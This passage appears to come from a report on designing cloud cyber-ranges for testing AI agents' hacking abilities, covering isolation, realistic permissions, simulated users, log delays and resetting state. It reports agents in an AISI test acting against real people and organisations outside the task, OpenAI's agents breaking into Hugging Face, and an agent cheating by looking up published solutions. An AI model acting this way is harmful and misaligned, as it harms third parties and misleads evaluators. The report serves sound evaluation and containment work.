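An imitation of a cloud provider is cheap to run and easy to isolate, but it has to combine layers of policy exactly as the provider does, including the exceptions. If it gets one exception wrong, an agent might complete the range with a request that the real provider would refuse, or fail after finding a route that the real provider would allow. Real accounts avoid this problem because the provider itself decides each request, but they make the agent harder to contain.

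In a test AISI ran on the open internet in July 2026, agents attempted one hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, they acted against real people and organisations outside the task, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. After these runs, AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face from another such test.

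Zero Energy avoided the danger by having no internet access. An agent in a real cloud account has to reach the provider's interface, which also serves every other customer. The November 2025 intruder tried an account number that may have belonged to a stranger, and an agent in a range could easily make the same mistake. The builder therefore needs a control that the agent can't alter and that blocks any request to an account outside the range.

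Cutting off internet access also keeps agents from cheating. One agent that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested on a commercial training lab appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14. A cloud range without internet access should still include a copy of the provider's documentation.

Realistic permissions are the hardest part to invent. In a real account, most permissions don't lead to further access. If the builder adds one over-broad permission to a tidy account, an agent can find it by noticing what looks out of place. Ghanem makes the related point that when software assembles a range from parts, the range tends to lose the connections that make a company coherent, such as a document in one place that reveals the layout of another.

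Copying a real organisation's settings without its data, as the institute did with its AWS platform, produces more realistic permissions. But the copy also shows where that organisation is weak, so the owner has good reason not to share it with other testers.

The account also needs activity besides the agent's. If the agent is the only one making requests, every alert is a true alert, and a defender could disable any identity that did anything. In the earlier base-rate example, legitimate sessions set off 111 times as many alerts as intruders did. A range without employees, inventory tools and deployment systems would therefore make defenders look far better than they are. It would also leave the agent with nothing to blend in with. Simulated users have to behave plausibly for weeks before the test starts, so that the logs contain a history to compare the agent's activity with.

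Those logs should arrive as late as they do in real life. A monitor that receives each log entry immediately would have several more minutes than AWS's customers have, which is enough to change the outcome of an eight-minute intrusion.

After each attempt, the builder has to restore everything the agent changed, including any keys and users it created. RAND saw one AI model use what a different model had already done to a target, which saved it time and money. A key left over from the first run could give the second agent administrator rights that it did not obtain itself.

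The range also has to stay current. Ghanem says that engineers struggle to keep even test copies of their own systems up to date, because they would rather spend the time securing the real ones. Zero Energy's software patches dated from before September 2026, and OpenAI's models attacked it in November. The builder of a network range can decide when to update it and can freeze the machines so that this year's models face the same test as last year's, but a cloud provider can change its services at any time. A model might do better in June than in January because it has improved, or because the provider has rewritten an error message.

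Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin, and two models solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. A cloud range might be solved just as quickly, so its builders would get more from a system that generates new accounts, with different permissions and different mistakes, than from one elaborate simulated company.
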